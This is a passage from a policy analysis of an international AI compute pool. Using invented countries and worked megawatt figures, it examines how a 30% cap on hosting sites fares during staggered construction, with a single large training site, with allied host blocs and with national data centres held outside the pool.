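For most members, the main return on a compute pool is computing time. They can divide the hours in proportion to what they pay, as EuroHPC does, so the cap on sites doesn't reduce anyone's entitlement. A still gets 40% of the hours although it hosts only 30% of the machines. Construction contracts are worth sharing fairly, but they would be a poor reason to turn down a safer set of sites.

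### The balance before every site is open

The cap applies to the finished pool, and the sites would not all open at the same time. Suppose the invented countries had the same waits for power as real ones, with N matching the Emirates, A the United States, B Britain, D South Korea and C Germany.

| Month | Site that opens | Running total | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | N, 100 MW | 100 MW | 0% |
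| 24 | A, 300 MW | 400 MW | 75% |
| 34 | B, 300 MW | 700 MW | 43% |
| 40 | D, 100 MW | 800 MW | 37.5% |
| 42 | C, 200 MW | 1,000 MW | 30% |

A would be above the cap for 18 months, and for ten of those months it would host three-quarters of the working machines. The 1946 plan for atomic plants had the same weakness.

The members could apply the cap from the first day, but nothing could run until month 40, when a fourth host would be ready. Even then A and B could each turn on only 150 megawatts. If all of A's site waited until month 42, the loss would be about $2.6 billion, three times the $877 million that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for an 18-month delay to a 100-megawatt American site.

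That is a large sacrifice, but the early months could be the most dangerous if AI is improving quickly. A compromise would be to open A's site in stages and speed up the others. If B's site could open at month 24, A's share would be 43% from the start instead of 75%. The members might get more safety for their money by paying for B's gas turbines than by keeping A's finished site idle.

Megawatts are also an imperfect measure, because later sites will probably have newer chips that do more computation per megawatt. If C's chips did twice as much per megawatt as everyone else's, C would have a third of the pool's computing power with a fifth of its electricity. C would then exceed the cap, and A's share would fall to 25%. The treaty should therefore cap computing capacity and require a new calculation whenever a host replaces its chips.

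### A training site that needs 500 megawatts

Suppose the pool needs 500 megawatts in one place to train its largest model. One country would then host half of the planned capacity, so no allocation could meet a 30% cap. The members could keep the cap by enlarging the pool to 1,667 megawatts, of which 500 is 30%, but they would have to build two-thirds more than planned.

The members could also accept the large site and compensate those with smaller ones. If A hosts 500 megawatts, B 250, C 167 and D 83, A receives half of the spending that follows the sites. The members can then give A 25% of the movable work, B 37.5%, C 25% and D 12.5%. Everyone gets a coefficient of 1, but A still has as many machines as all the others together, so the compensation makes B, C and D no safer.

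Putting the large site in N would keep it away from A but cost far more. N would take 30 of every 100 spent, and the members' average coefficient would fall to 0.70. Choosing N because it is harmless would also give it a lot of power, since it would become the only country with a site big enough for the largest training run.

It might work better for each country to hold different layers of the model, so that a host that seized its site would have only part of the weights and part of the machinery for using them. *PowerScale* reports that Microsoft already divides models between sites, but describes the approach as inefficient and fragile over ordinary networks. NVIDIA is more favourable, listing a form of it among the methods suited to links between data centres. A failure at one site could stop the whole training run. Users of the finished model would also depend on every country, unless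 the members made complete copies and so gave up the protection against seizure.

Before choosing any of these remedies, members should question whether they need 500 megawatts in one place. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses because they are simpler to run, but its calculation spread a 10,000-megawatt training run across sites of 300 to 800 megawatts. Separate sites of 200 or 300 megawatts could probably train the same model with some loss of efficiency, at least on one continent. A state that hopes to host the large site has a reason to exaggerate that loss, so the members could ask engineers from several countries to run a test before writing the requirement into a treaty.

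The requirement would also grow. Epoch AI projects that the largest training runs will use 4,000 to 16,000 megawatts by 2030, so a pool would soon need several times its original 1,000 megawatts to match them. Members that had made an exception for one large site would probably face a request for a larger one.

### When two hosts are allies

The first allocation gives A and B 300 megawatts each. If they are close allies, they could act together to seize 60% of the pool. To prevent any two hosts from holding half, members would have to keep every share below 25%, which requires at least five hosts. Otherwise the cap has to apply to blocs as well as single states.

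A 30% limit on each bloc is barely possible here. A could host 170 megawatts, B 130, C 270, D 130 and N 300. N would receive 18% of spending, so the members' average coefficient would be 0.82. Every member would get that return only if A and B received 98.5% of the movable work. A and B would pay 70% of the cost while hosting 30% of the machines, and would probably withdraw.

A less demanding rule would limit each state to 30% and each bloc to 50%. A could then host 280 megawatts, B 220, C 250, D 150 and N 100. The members' average coefficient is still 0.94, and A and B together need 89.5% of the movable work for equal returns. C, D and N together have as many machines as A and B. This balance is much weaker, but A and B might accept it because they keep half of the sites.

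The members would have to decide who counts as an ally. They could use an existing defence treaty as the test, though states also cooperate without one, and friendly governments sometimes fall out. N's position is especially important because if it sided with A and B, the three would have 60% under the looser rule. Under the strict rule, that alliance would leave only three blocs in the pool, so no allocation could satisfy the cap. A sensible treaty would let members demand a new allocation when alliances change, although moving working data centres would be slow and expensive.

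### National data centres outside the pool

Like Forethought's even split, all these calculations leave out machines the members already own. In 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the world's advanced AI computing, China 14% and the European Union less than 5%, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

Suppose A has 3,000 megawatts of its own and all the others together have 1,000, all using the same kind of chips. If A seized the 300 megawatts it hosts of the 1,000-megawatt pool, it would control 3,300 of the total of 5,000, or 66%. If the members had put none of the pool in A, it would still have 60%. Reducing A's share to 30% would require a pool of 6,000 megawatts, all of it in other countries, and A could raise its share again by building more at home.

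A training run that takes 100 days on the whole pool would take 333 days on A's 300-megawatt share alone. This delay would give the other members time to respond. But A could do the same run in about 33 days on its national machines, and seizing its share of the pool would save it only three days. The cap therefore protects the others much better from a host with few machines of its own, such as N, than from A.

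The members could count A's national capacity against its share and give it no site. B would host 300 megawatts, C 270, D 130 and N 300. A could still get the same return as everyone else, a coefficient of 0.82, if it received 82% of the movable work. Siting the pool this way would make it a counterweight to A, because the other countries would have 2,000 megawatts against A's 3,000. A would also pay 40% of the construction cost, so it seems unlikely to agree unless it badly needed the others' money, electricity or equipment.

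A more promising approach lets A host some of the pool but restricts what it does with its national machines. Inspectors would have to check that A was not using them for a large training run. The members would also need to divide the keys to the model's weights among themselves, because otherwise A could load a copy onto its own 3,000 megawatts of machines.
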